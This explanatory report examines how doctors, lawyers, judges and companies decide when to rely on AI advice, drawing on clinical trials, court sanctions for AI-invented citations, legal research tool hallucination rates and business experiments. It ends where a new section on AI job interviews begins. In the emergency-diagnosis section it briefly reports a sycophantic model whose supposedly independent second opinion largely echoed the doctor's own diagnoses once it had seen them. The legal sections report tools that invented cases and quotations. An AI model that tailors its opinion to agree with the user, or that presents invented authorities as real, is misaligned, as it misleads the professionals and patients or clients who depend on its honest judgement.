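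In an earlier study with the same cases, doctors who had an ordinary version of the model did not do significantly better than those without it. The way a system presents its advice may therefore matter a great deal, although testing both versions in one trial would give stronger evidence than comparing two separate studies. After seeing the second opinion, doctors improved their final diagnosis and next steps in 52 of 146 cases but made them worse in 12.

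The second opinion was also less independent than it looked. In the cases that the researchers checked, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 percent of the time when it had already seen the doctor's answer, compared with 3 percent when it went first. Arjun Manrai, a senior author on the Boston study, warns in Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows* that models can be sycophantic, meaning they tend to agree with the user. A doctor can get a more independent second opinion by giving the model the patient's details without her own diagnosis.

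### Choosing treatment

Brodeur and colleagues also tested treatment decisions on five written cases. The model's median score was 89 percent, compared with 34 percent for doctors with ordinary resources and 41 percent for doctors with GPT-4. allenlimd argues in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that the 55-point gap between the model and doctors with ordinary resources does not clearly show the model is better. The doctors' scores came from an earlier study, and a scoring list can reward whoever writes down the most, while a doctor may leave out a step she would take without thinking.

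*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a trial of whether such advice helps real patients at 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, provide most of the care there. The researchers randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without a system built on GPT-4o. The system read what the officer typed into the patient's record and automatically offered advice, including a red alert if it classified something in the record as wrong or harmful. Officers could ignore the advice.

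The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and the main analysis covered 9,347. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients whose officer had the AI and 2.0 percent of those whose officer did not. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, however, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure (the number of failures divided by the number of successes) were 23 percent lower with the AI, an odds ratio of 0.77.

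As with the drug that mostly young patients took, confounding can make the raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, in this case if more of the patients in the AI group attended clinics where treatment fails more often. An invented example with two clinics gives the same raw percentages as the trial:

| | Treatment failures without AI | Treatment failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with milder cases | 20 of 2,000 (1.0%) | 4 of 500 (0.8%) |
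| Clinic with harder cases | 60 of 2,000 (3.0%) | 84 of 3,500 (2.4%) |
| Both clinics | 80 of 4,000 (2.0%) | 88 of 4,000 (2.2%) |

The AI reduces failures by a fifth in each clinic, and comparing patients within each clinic gives an odds ratio of about 0.8.

Patients in the Kenyan trial were spread just as unevenly. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other, while another contributed 90 to the AI group and 585 to the other. This can happen by chance when researchers randomise 103 officers instead of thousands of patients, and it probably explains much of the reversal. The adjusted ratio is the better estimate, but its confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial does not show that the AI prevented any failures. Agweyu and colleagues give a plausible range from 13 fewer failures to 1 more per 1,000 patients.

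Experts who reviewed the written records of 2,000 consultations were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had the AI. But the researchers found no clear improvement in how officers prescribed antibiotics for fever or treated high blood pressure, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care.

The officers also left much of the advice unused. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in about 92 percent of them. The officers followed it fully in only 19.5 percent of cases, partly in 57.3 percent and not at all in 23.2 percent. The experts considered the officers' responses unjustified in 71.6 percent of cases. Officers may sometimes have had good reasons that were not in the record, such as a patient being unable to afford the recommended test, but such reasons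 are unlikely to explain most of the gap.

The trial therefore measured the effect of offering advice, which may be smaller than the effect of following it. It also took place in clinics that already audited their staff's work and gave feedback, so the same system might help more where care is worse. Of the reviewed alerts, 4 percent were at least somewhat unsafe, so requiring officers to follow every alert would have harmed some patients.

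### When the AI is wrong

Doctors can also trust an AI system far too much. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked 223 physicians to treat a fictitious disease in two online experiments. Each physician saw 60 patients. An AI had labelled half of them highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

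In the first experiment, 70 percent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it, whatever their label. The physicians gave it to 89 percent of the "highly sensitive" patients but only 56 percent of the others. The wrong label prevented about five of the 30 "less sensitive" patients from recovering. Afterwards, the physicians still rated the drug as more effective for the "highly sensitive" group.

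The drug in the second experiment did nothing, since 70 percent of patients recovered with or without it. On a scale from 0 to 100, the physicians rated its effectiveness at 68 for "highly sensitive" patients and 47 for the others, although the correct rating was 0 for both. They had given it to 78 percent of the "highly sensitive" patients and watched most of them recover. To discover that it was useless, they would have had to leave more of these patients untreated and compare the results.

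In practice, doctors know much more about their patients than a label, and Vinas and colleagues accept that their task may have been too artificial to predict behaviour in a hospital. They also didn't tell the physicians whether anyone had tested the AI. Even so, the experiments are worrying because the physicians received immediate and accurate feedback on every patient, which is more than most doctors get.

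In these experiments, the Kenyan officers saw a red alert marking something they had already written as wrong, whereas the physicians saw the label before they had formed an opinion, and nothing else competed with it. *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions* (Marwaha, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes the officers' problem. An algorithm can improve on a doctor's judgement only where the two conflict, but doctors don't know how to use a prediction that conflicts with what they believe.

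Giving the AI's opinion first seems to increase its influence, whether the opinion is right or wrong. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the advice was usually good, and doctors who saw it first scored about 9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who saw it second. In the experiments by Vinas and colleagues, the advice was wrong, and presenting it first gave it too much influence. A hospital should therefore find out how accurate a system is on its own patients before deciding whether to show doctors the system's advice first.

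### Will doctors' review make AI care worse?

If doctors reject good advice and accept bad advice, it may be better to leave them out. In August 2026 Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argued this in the medical journal JAMA, in an essay called *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*. Their argument runs:

1. Language models already match or beat doctors at gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing chronic diseases.
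2. When AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than people and AI together.
3. The gap will widen, because AI is improving while doctors who rely on it lose their skills.
4. Doctors who review the AI's decisions will therefore make care worse.

They expect AI to be ready to do some of this work without a doctor by 2030.

Two of the four have money at stake. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an online primary care company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). Their financial interest is a reason to check their evidence carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

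Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis of 106 experiments and a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies provide good support for the second step. Emanuel told Southwick that if an AI is right 99.9 percent of the time, a doctor who corrects it is more likely to introduce a mistake than to remove one. He is right about the arithmetic, but a doctor could still help by handling only the cases in which the AI is unsure.

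The first step, that AI may outperform doctors, is weaker because most of the evidence comes from simulated patients or written cases. In one study the essay cites, doctors judged Google's AMIE system better than physicians at taking a medical history in simulated consultations. In another, a Microsoft system diagnosed 56 difficult cases correctly about four times as often as doctors did, but the doctors could not consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet, as they could in a hospital. Topol replied that the claim "remains unproven" because the studies did not take place in real practice.

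*Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* raises a related objection. Hospitals have measured for decades whether staff follow recommended procedures, and better scores don't always mean healthier patients. Ranji, a physician, cites the Kenyan trial, in which the notes improved but treatment failures did not clearly fall. His warning about what to measure is fair, but the trial tested officers who could ignore the AI, not the AI alone. Emanuel could reply that the officers' unjustified responses were the problem he describes. Only a trial comparing patients treated by officers who can ignore the AI with patients treated by the AI alone could resolve the disagreement.

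The AMA rejects the essay's conclusion altogether. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, its chief executive, John Whyte, asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in the emergency room. He also doubted that doing a diagnostic test amounts to practising medicine. The AMA represents doctors, so it has an interest in the answer too. Whyte's question about chest pain is about what patients want, not which treatment would be more accurate. His point about diagnosis is stronger, because even with a correct diagnosis, someone must still decide whether a patient of 85 should have a risky operation.

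Prasad, another physician, reports a fierce response from doctors online but thinks it is entirely possible that AI will make some medical decisions better than most doctors. Emanuel agrees that only a few of the studies took place in real clinics. He says such trials are difficult because there are no rules on regulation, liability and payment. But regulators will want evidence from trials before they write those rules.

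### Do doctors lose their skills?

The essay's third step depends partly on doctors losing skill. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. It compares colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI after its introduction with those from the three months before.

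Before doctors started using the AI system, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients. Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found adenomas in only 22.4 percent. The doctors were experienced, so lack of training is unlikely to explain the fall. They may have grown used to waiting for the software to point things out.

But this was not a randomised trial, so changes in the patients or the workload between the two periods could explain the result. A few months of data also cannot show whether the loss is permanent. A better test, proposed by Wang and Baiocchi, would take the AI away from a randomly chosen group of doctors and compare them with doctors who had never used it.

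If the effect is real, it is a problem for both sides of the JAMA dispute. A doctor who has lost the ability to find adenomas by herself is a poor check on the software. Yet Emanuel accepts that hospitals will need skilled doctors when a power cut or a cyberattack shuts down their computers. Those doctors would need regular practice without AI, even if that meant slightly worse care for some of their patients.

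### What doctors already delegate

A few medical decisions already take effect without a doctor approving each one, mostly where a doctor has made the difficult judgement beforehand. Insulin dosing is the clearest example. People with type 2 diabetes often need several dose changes after they start insulin, and waiting for an appointment each time is slow. In a small randomised trial published in 2023, patients told a voice assistant their blood sugar readings, and it adjusted their dose according to a plan that a clinician had prescribed. Medical Economics reports that they reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for patients receiving standard care.

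Such a plan might add two units of insulin when the morning reading is too high, subtract four when it is too low, and tell the patient to call the clinic before going above 60 units. (These numbers are only an illustration.) The software needs little judgement to follow these rules. The next morning's reading shows whether the change worked, and the upper limit restricts the harm a mistake can do. Insulin pumps that adjust the dose every few minutes also work within settings chosen for the patient.

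Renewing a prescription requires somewhat more judgement. In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system made by Doctronic renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. As announced, the pilot covered about 190 common drugs and excluded painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the system handled that class by itself. The system was to pass uncertain cases to a doctor.

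The system renews prescriptions for patients whom a doctor has already diagnosed and put on a drug, so it only has to decide whether anything has changed that makes it unsafe to continue. Some of these patients would otherwise probably run out of tablets. But the first 250 cases can reveal only common mistakes. By the rule of three, 250 renewals without an error would still be compatible with an error rate of up to about 1.2 percent. The system may also miss a patient whose kidneys are slowly failing, because she can feel well and answer every question truthfully even though the drug has become dangerous for her.

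How often an AI system passes cases on to a doctor matters as much as how often it is right. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* discusses a study of online urgent care in which the AI gave no recommendation in 21 percent of cases, even though the researchers had chosen simple complaints. A clinic that adopted such a system would still need enough doctors to see about a fifth of its patients, and those might well be the harder cases.

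In the US, the amount of testing a system needs before doctors can use it depends partly on whether the law treats it as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices. Under a 2016 law, software that supports clinical decisions is not a device if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as an X-ray or a heart trace.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
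- It supports a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
- It lets the professional review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she does not have to rely mainly on the software.

The mammography system in MASAI would count as a device because it reads images. A language model that suggests diagnoses to a doctor from her notes may not, if she can check the basis for its suggestions. The same model would no longer meet the third condition if it advised patients directly. In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance and relaxed its approach to software that gives a single recommendation, as long as only one option is medically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

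The fourth condition assumes that a doctor who can review the grounds will do so, and do it well. The physicians in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues had all the evidence they needed to reject the labels but didn't use it.

In a discussion paper published in August 2026, the FDA considered assessing devices based on generative AI much as physicians are assessed, according to Axios. New doctors pass written exams and then treat patients under supervision for years before they work alone. Language models have done very well on written exams, but only a few, such as the one in Kenya, have been tested in a large trial with real patients.

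## How do lawyers and judges decide when to rely on AI output?

Anyone can look up whether a court decision cited by an AI system exists, but it is much harder to notice that the system has misdescribed a real decision or missed an important one. Courts generally let lawyers use AI but expect them to read every decision they cite. Judges may use it too, though under current guidance they should not let it decide cases.

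### Five kinds of legal work

Suppose a tenant sues her landlord for keeping her deposit. Her lawyer could use AI for the first four tasks below, and the judge could in principle use it for the fifth.

| Task | Question for the AI | Possible mistake | How to find the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding authorities (laws and earlier decisions) | Which decisions help the tenant? | Invents one, or misses the most important | Read each one, then search again for others |
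| Summarising documents | What did the landlord admit in 300 pages of emails? | Leaves out the email that matters | Read the emails |
| Drafting | What should her written argument contain? | Concedes a point she could have won | Have a lawyer who knows the case read it |
| Predicting outcomes | How likely is she to win? | Is overconfident | Compare many past predictions with results |
| Deciding the case | Must the landlord pay? | Misapplies the law or believes the wrong person | Appeal, though appeal judges may also disagree |

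*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) assumes that AI summaries of sworn testimony will contain mistakes and aims to point reviewers to omissions and unsupported claims. AI drafts can also contain strategic mistakes. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes tests published by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings.

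### Fake cases and misdescribed ones

*Mata v. Avianca* (2023) was the first well-known case of invented citations. Two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim against an airline and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court asked for copies, they submitted texts that ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

In American case citations, "908 F.3d 49" means page 49 of volume 908 in the third series of the Federal Reporter, which publishes decisions of the federal appeals courts. A lawyer recently gave this citation for a consumer case, but it leads to a criminal appeal. Hicks describes free software that checks citations against a database of more than 18 million. Searching for a case by name is less reliable, because judges quote fake cases when they reprimand the people who cited them, so a fake name can turn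 up in a real decision. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes the warnings that Westlaw and Lexis, the main US legal databases, attach to such decisions.

Checking a holding, the legal point that a court decided, takes longer because somebody has to read the decision. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender describes asking AI research tools whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. A tool might answer that the state's courts are split and cite a real case that does not support the claim. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* notes that such a citation also passes a citator, a service that shows whether later courts have overturned a decision.

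Even when an AI describes a court decision accurately, the decision may not support the lawyer's argument. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that the decision must also fit the jurisdiction, date, court and stage of the case. For example, a Texas court does not have to follow an Ohio ruling on deposits, and the law may have changed since a 2015 ruling.

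A missed precedent is even harder to detect, because there is no citation to look up. The tenant's lawyer can only search again in a different way. The landlord's lawyer has a strong reason to find any decision that hurts the tenant's case, but no reason to mention one that would help it.

Some lawyers remove a visible error but keep the false statement of law. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who deleted the quotation marks around invented quotations but kept the claims they had supported. An Oregon court called a similar correction a cover-up.

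Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports an analysis of 3,609 documented errors, of which 53 percent were invented citations, 26 percent misrepresented real cases and 20 percent were false quotations. These shares depend on which errors people notice. If readers caught 90 percent of the invented citations but only 30 percent of the misrepresented cases, misrepresentation would be the more common error.

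### What a count of court decisions can show

The French lawyer and researcher Damien Charlotin keeps the best-known list of these incidents, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It covers decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. Some of these decisions led to fines and others only to warnings, and in a few cases nobody confirmed that AI was involved. The list had 2,334 cases in November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). A separate British list had reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases by October, according to *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026).

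The legal data company Vaquill analysed Charlotin's list in October and found that 885 of the 1,492 US entries, or 59 percent, involved people representing themselves. Lawyers accounted for 587. Stanford CIS analysed 114 cases involving American lawyers and found that the lawyers overwhelmingly worked alone or in small firms.

No one can calculate an error rate from the list, because nobody knows how many court filings people have written with AI or how many fakes went unnoticed. Assuming 2.3 million such filings, about one in 1,000 contained a fake if courts caught every one, and about one in 100 did if courts caught only a tenth. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered, and he may be right, but his list can't confirm it.

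The number of recorded cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better AI models and tools. But *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites research in which the rate of invented citations did not consistently fall over eight generations of ChatGPT models. Both could be true if more people now use tools that search for real cases, or check citations before filing. The mistakes may also have become harder to spot. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a federal appeals court as saying in February that the problem now often involves false quotations or misstatements of law.

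### Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue

A New York lawyer lost his client's case after he used AI to check his citations instead of reading the decisions. The lawyer, Steven Feldman, worked alone and represented Affable Avenue, one of several sellers that the toy company Flycatcher had sued for trademark infringement and other offences. In June 2025 he filed a brief asking the court to dismiss the claims. Fourteen of the 60 cases it cited did not exist, and it attributed false quotations to others.

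In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* (2026), Judge Katherine Polk Failla writes that Joel MacMull, a lawyer for another defendant, sent Feldman a list of the errors two days after Feldman filed the brief. Feldman asked MacMull to check a new draft and falsely claimed that he had already told the court about the errors. MacMull then reported them himself.

When Failla ordered Feldman to explain, he sent a reply about the scribes of ancient libraries. In it, he attributed a quotation to the *Mata* ruling that came from an article about the ruling. In August, two weeks before a hearing on his conduct, he submitted another brief that cited a non-existent case.

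Feldman said under oath that he had found cases through Google and then put his first brief through three rounds of AI review. He used the research tool vLex, then the citation checker Paxton AI, then AI again. He admitted he had not fully checked the citations himself. He could have used Westlaw or Lexis at a bar association library, but said he didn't have time to go.

Failla disbelieved much of this, so his account is poor evidence of how well those tools catch errors. But she held that even if it were all true, he would have broken the rules by citing cases without reading them. She also found that he acted in bad faith, because he either knew his use of AI would probably produce false citations or deliberately avoided finding out.

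On 5 February 2026, the judge entered default judgment against Affable, so it lost without a ruling on whether Flycatcher's claims were true. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) says the client's remaining remedy is presumably to sue its lawyer for malpractice.

In October Failla ordered Feldman to pay MacMull $38,877.59 of the $43,086.59 MacMull had requested for his fees and costs. According to Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026), she reduced the fees by 10 percent, largely because Feldman had limited means. Because courts depend on opposing lawyers to report false citations, she rejected Feldman's argument that MacMull's work had been unnecessary.

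### How often do research tools get the law wrong?

Legal research companies use retrieval-augmented generation to try to prevent invented citations. The software searches a legal database for relevant documents and gives them to a language model along with the question. The model can then copy the date of a ruling from a document instead of producing one that sounds right. But the search may return a ruling from the wrong state because its wording is similar, and the model may misread a ruling even when the search finds the right one.

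Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested three such tools with more than 200 questions in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024; published in a journal in 2025). They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported it. Lexis+ AI answered 65 percent of the questions accurately and hallucinated on about 17 percent. Westlaw's tool was accurate on 42 percent and hallucinated on about 33 percent, and in one answer it invented a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules.

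The third tool, Ask Practical Law AI, hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI, but it also refused to answer or gave no proper source for more than 60 percent of the questions. More than two in five of its complete answers were therefore hallucinations, compared with about one in five for Lexis+ AI.

All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4, which had no legal database. The products have changed since 2024, and the researchers designed their questions to expose weaknesses, so a lawyer can't assume she will see the same rates in her own work.

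A newer test, by Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, covered eight experimental systems rather than commercial products. The questions concerned European data protection law and a national civil code. In the best system overall, which used GPT-5, only 1.5 percent of claims about data protection were unsupported or wrong, but 20 percent of answers contained at least one such claim. The answers were long, with an average of about 18 claims each. If errors occurred at random, an answer of that length would contain at least one

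1 − 0.985¹⁸ ≈ 24 percent of the time.

On the civil code, the same system made such an error in 8 percent of its answers, while the worst systems did so in nearly half. Questions based on a false assumption were especially likely to produce errors, which is a particular danger for people who don't know the law well enough to ask the right question.

Human researchers make mistakes too. In an October 2025 test by the company Vals AI, four AI products scored between 74 and 78 percent on legal research questions, while lawyers working without AI scored 69 percent. The four products included ChatGPT but not Westlaw or Lexis.

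### Does AI improve lawyers' work?

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 127 law students were given six tasks, such as writing a persuasive letter or analysing the document that begins a lawsuit. Students were randomly assigned to do each task without AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview, or with Vincent AI, a legal tool that retrieves sources.

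Vincent and o1-preview both improved the quality of the students' work. They also raised productivity, meaning quality relative to time spent, in five of the six tasks. The increases ranged from 38 to 115 percent with Vincent and from 34 to 140 percent with o1-preview. Students who used o1-preview wrote deeper analyses but included some hallucinations. Students who used Vincent had about as many hallucinations in their work as students without AI.

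However, the students had no real clients, and no opposing lawyer challenged their arguments. The trial also can't show whether a lawyer would still check the output carefully after a year of daily use.

### Predicting who will win

Lawyers need predictions to decide whether to settle. Suppose the tenant's lawyer has another client, who would receive $100,000 if he won at trial and nothing if he lost. The trial would cost him $20,000 either way. With a 60 percent chance of winning, going to trial is worth 0.6 × 100,000 − 20,000 = $40,000 on average, so an offer of $45,000 is better. With a 70 percent chance, a trial is worth $50,000 on average and the offer is too low.

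Formulas have sometimes predicted court decisions better than lawyers, just as they have outperformed experts in other fields. *The Supreme Court Forecasting Project* (2004), by Ruger, Kim and colleagues, compared a model with legal experts at predicting the US Supreme Court's decisions for one term before they were made. The model used six general facts about each case and was right about 75 percent of the time, while the experts were right 59 percent of the time.

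Ordinary disputes provide worse data because most of them settle, and those that reach a verdict are not a random sample, just as the released defendants in the bail study were not. But lawyers' estimates are not reliable either. In a 2010 study, Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues asked 481 American lawyers how likely they were to achieve their minimum goal in a case. On average, the lawyers were overconfident, and those with more experience were no better calibrated.

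### The lawyer's duty to verify

In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association advises lawyers that how much they must check AI output depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts does not always have to read every contract herself if she has tested the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate. The size of that test matters because, by the rule of three, 60 accurate summaries with no errors would still be compatible with an error rate of about 5 percent.

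Lawyers need to check every citation in a court filing, not just a sample. The federal appeals court for New York held in *Park v. Kim* (2024) that lawyers must at least read the authorities they rely on. This duty still applies when they use a specialised product. Vaquill found dozens of entries in Charlotin's list that named tools sold to lawyers, although most entries don't identify the tool.

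The High Court in England reached a similar conclusion in *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025). It held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, and that lawyers who rely on someone else's research have the same duty. The ruling covered two cases. In one, a barrister had cited five non-existent cases on behalf of a homeless man. In the other, a solicitor had relied on legal research done by his client, and 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The judges referred both lawyers to their regulators and warned that deliberately putting false material before a court could be a crime.

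How a lawyer responds to a mistake can affect the penalty. Vaquill quotes a 2026 ruling in which a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming.

### When judges use AI

In July 2025 two US federal judges withdrew orders after lawyers in the cases pointed out errors in them. Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi later told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee that their staff had used AI. An intern in Neals's court had used ChatGPT, and a law clerk in Wingate's had used Perplexity. Both judges said the drafts had been released before their usual review.

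Wingate's order had temporarily blocked a Mississippi law restricting diversity teaching in public schools. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that the order misidentified the parties, quoted legislative text that did not exist and cited statements by fictitious people. Wingate called the errors clerical and said they had not affected his reasoning. In October 2026 an appeals court cancelled a later order and reassigned the case to another judge, because an observer might question whether the proceedings were impartial.

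A judge's false citation can do more damage than a lawyer's. An opposing lawyer can challenge a false claim before the court rules on it, but an order takes effect at once, and the losing side may have to appeal to correct it.

### A risk score that the defendant could not examine

Judges were using predictive models long before language models appeared. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to charges connected with a drive-by shooting, and the judge who sentenced him to six years in prison mentioned his high scores on COMPAS, a proprietary system for predicting reoffending. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), he argued before the Wisconsin Supreme Court that using the scores was unfair because the system's developer kept its method secret, so he could not challenge how the system had weighed the facts about him.

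The court upheld the sentence, reasoning that Loomis could check the facts that went into the score and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But it ruled that judges must not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required reports containing the scores to include a warning to judges that the method is secret and that some studies had questioned whether COMPAS rates minority offenders as too risky.

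The warnings are a weak safeguard because they give a judge reasons to doubt every score but no way to tell which scores are wrong. A defendant who can confirm that his age and record are correct still can't find out whether the model gave his age too much weight.

### Would a language model decide like a judge?

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had already run with 31 US federal judges. Each judge decided an appeal in a fictional war crimes case. The original researchers varied whether the defendant was portrayed sympathetically and whether precedent supported the lower court's decision.

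The sympathetic portrayal influenced the judges, but precedent had little detectable effect on them. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored the portrayal, much as law students had in the same experiment. Posner and Saran tried various instructions to make the model behave more like the judges, without success.

GPT-4o did badly when measured by agreement with experienced judges, but it may have done better than they did at applying the law regardless of who the defendant was. In a 2026 follow-up with a different experiment, Posner and Saran report that GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while federal judges did so about half the time. But a judge may have good reasons to depart from a rule that would produce an unjust result, and the experiments can't show whether these judges had such reasons.

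The experiments also left out much of what trial judges do. The model received a short written file with the facts already established, and did not have to decide which of two witnesses was lying. (Whether people should have a right to a human judge is a separate question.)

### What judges may delegate

In July 2025 the US federal courts issued interim guidance that lets judges and their staff use AI but cautions them against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases. Under the guidance, users should verify the output independently and remain accountable for it. Individual courts can set more detailed rules. According to *Commit or Abstain?*, California requires its courts to adopt generative AI policies that address hallucinations.

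Guidance for judges in England and Wales, updated in October 2025, lists summarising text and administrative work as potentially useful applications of AI, but does not recommend AI for legal analysis or for research that judges can't verify. Judges remain personally responsible for everything issued in their name. Summaries still need care, because a judge who reads only a summary of a witness's evidence has let the AI choose which parts she considers.

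Lawyers and judges face growing pressure to delegate work to AI, partly because AI makes it easier for other people to file court documents. In Law360's *Glut Of AI Filings Bogs Down Courts' Workload*, a judge in Washington state describes people without lawyers who can now file ten motions in 20 minutes. One document, which she believes a chatbot wrote, described the law accurately but was irrelevant to the case.

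Some courts are experimenting with AI in debt collection cases. Software could check whether a creditor has attached the contract and whether the amounts add up, because fixed rules settle both questions. If the debtor says she paid in cash and the creditor denies it, somebody still has to judge whom to believe.

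## How do companies decide which judgements to hand to AI?

Some companies sort decisions by how clearly the data settles them and how much harm a mistake would do. A company also needs to know whether it would find out if the system were wrong. It usually learns about fraud within weeks and about a bad hire within months, but it may never learn whether entering a new market was the right choice.

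### Three kinds of business judgement

Decisions about fraud, credit and prices are frequent, and most have a result that a company can record. A card company can let a new fraud model handle a random half of its payments, keep the old model for the rest and compare the losses. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, it needs roughly this many decisions in each half:

n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/d²

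Here p is the average rate of the outcome and d is the difference between the two rates. If the new model would reduce undetected fraud from 0.10 to 0.09 percent of payments, the company needs about 1.5 million payments in each half. A large card network handles more than that in a day.

Assessments of people are much harder to test. Suppose an employer wants to know whether a screening tool raises the share of new staff who stay for a year from 70 to 75 percent. By the same formula, it needs about 1,280 hires with the tool and as many without. If it hires 100 people a year, the test will take more than 25 years. Like a lender, the employer also never sees how rejected applicants would have done.

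A strategic choice, such as buying a competitor, may happen only once. If it goes badly, the AI's advice may have been poor, managers may have handled the purchase badly, or the economy may have weakened. The company can't repeat the year without the purchase to find out.

The best evidence therefore comes from the first kind. In *The Impact of Credit Scoring on Consumer Lending*, Einav, Jenkins and Levin (2013) studied a large American car lender that introduced automated credit scores. They estimated that scoring raised profits by roughly $1,000 per loan, by screening out risky borrowers and letting the lender offer larger loans to safe ones.

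Frequent decisions can still go wrong when the results arrive late. The property company Zillow used price forecasts to buy homes that it planned to resell within months. By the time it learned from resale prices that it was paying too much, it had bought thousands more. The forecasts were also too high for many homes, so the errors didn't cancel out. In November 2021, Zillow announced that it would close its home-buying business, after writing down the value of its homes by $304 million in one quarter.

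### What 758 consultants did with GPT-4

The best-known experiment on AI in office work is now mainly of historical interest, because it used GPT-4 in 2023. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues gave business problems to 758 Boston Consulting Group staff and let only some of them use the model. About half of the staff worked on 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, such as proposing and marketing a new shoe. In that half, those with GPT-4 completed 12 percent more tasks than those without it, worked 25 percent faster and produced work that graders rated about 40 percent higher.

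The other consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands deserved investment. To mislead the model, the researchers made the spreadsheet suggest one answer and details in the interview notes point to another. About 84 percent of the consultants without AI chose the right brand, compared with 70 percent of those who used AI without training and 60 percent of those who had been trained to use it. Graders still preferred how the AI users wrote up their recommendations, so a manager who judged the reports by how well they were argued could easily have trusted the wrong ones.

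HBS AI Institute's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026) notes that the study did not appear in a peer-reviewed journal until March 2026. Newer models may well solve the brand case, but the study's warning about people doesn't depend on that case, because the consultants couldn't tell that this task suited the model less than the others.

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment, run in 2024 at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. Individuals with AI produced product proposals about as good as those of two-person teams without it. The study did not include a task built to mislead the model, so it can't show whether people had become better at noticing such tasks. Quality was again judged by expert graders, not by sales.

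### Letting AI interview applicants

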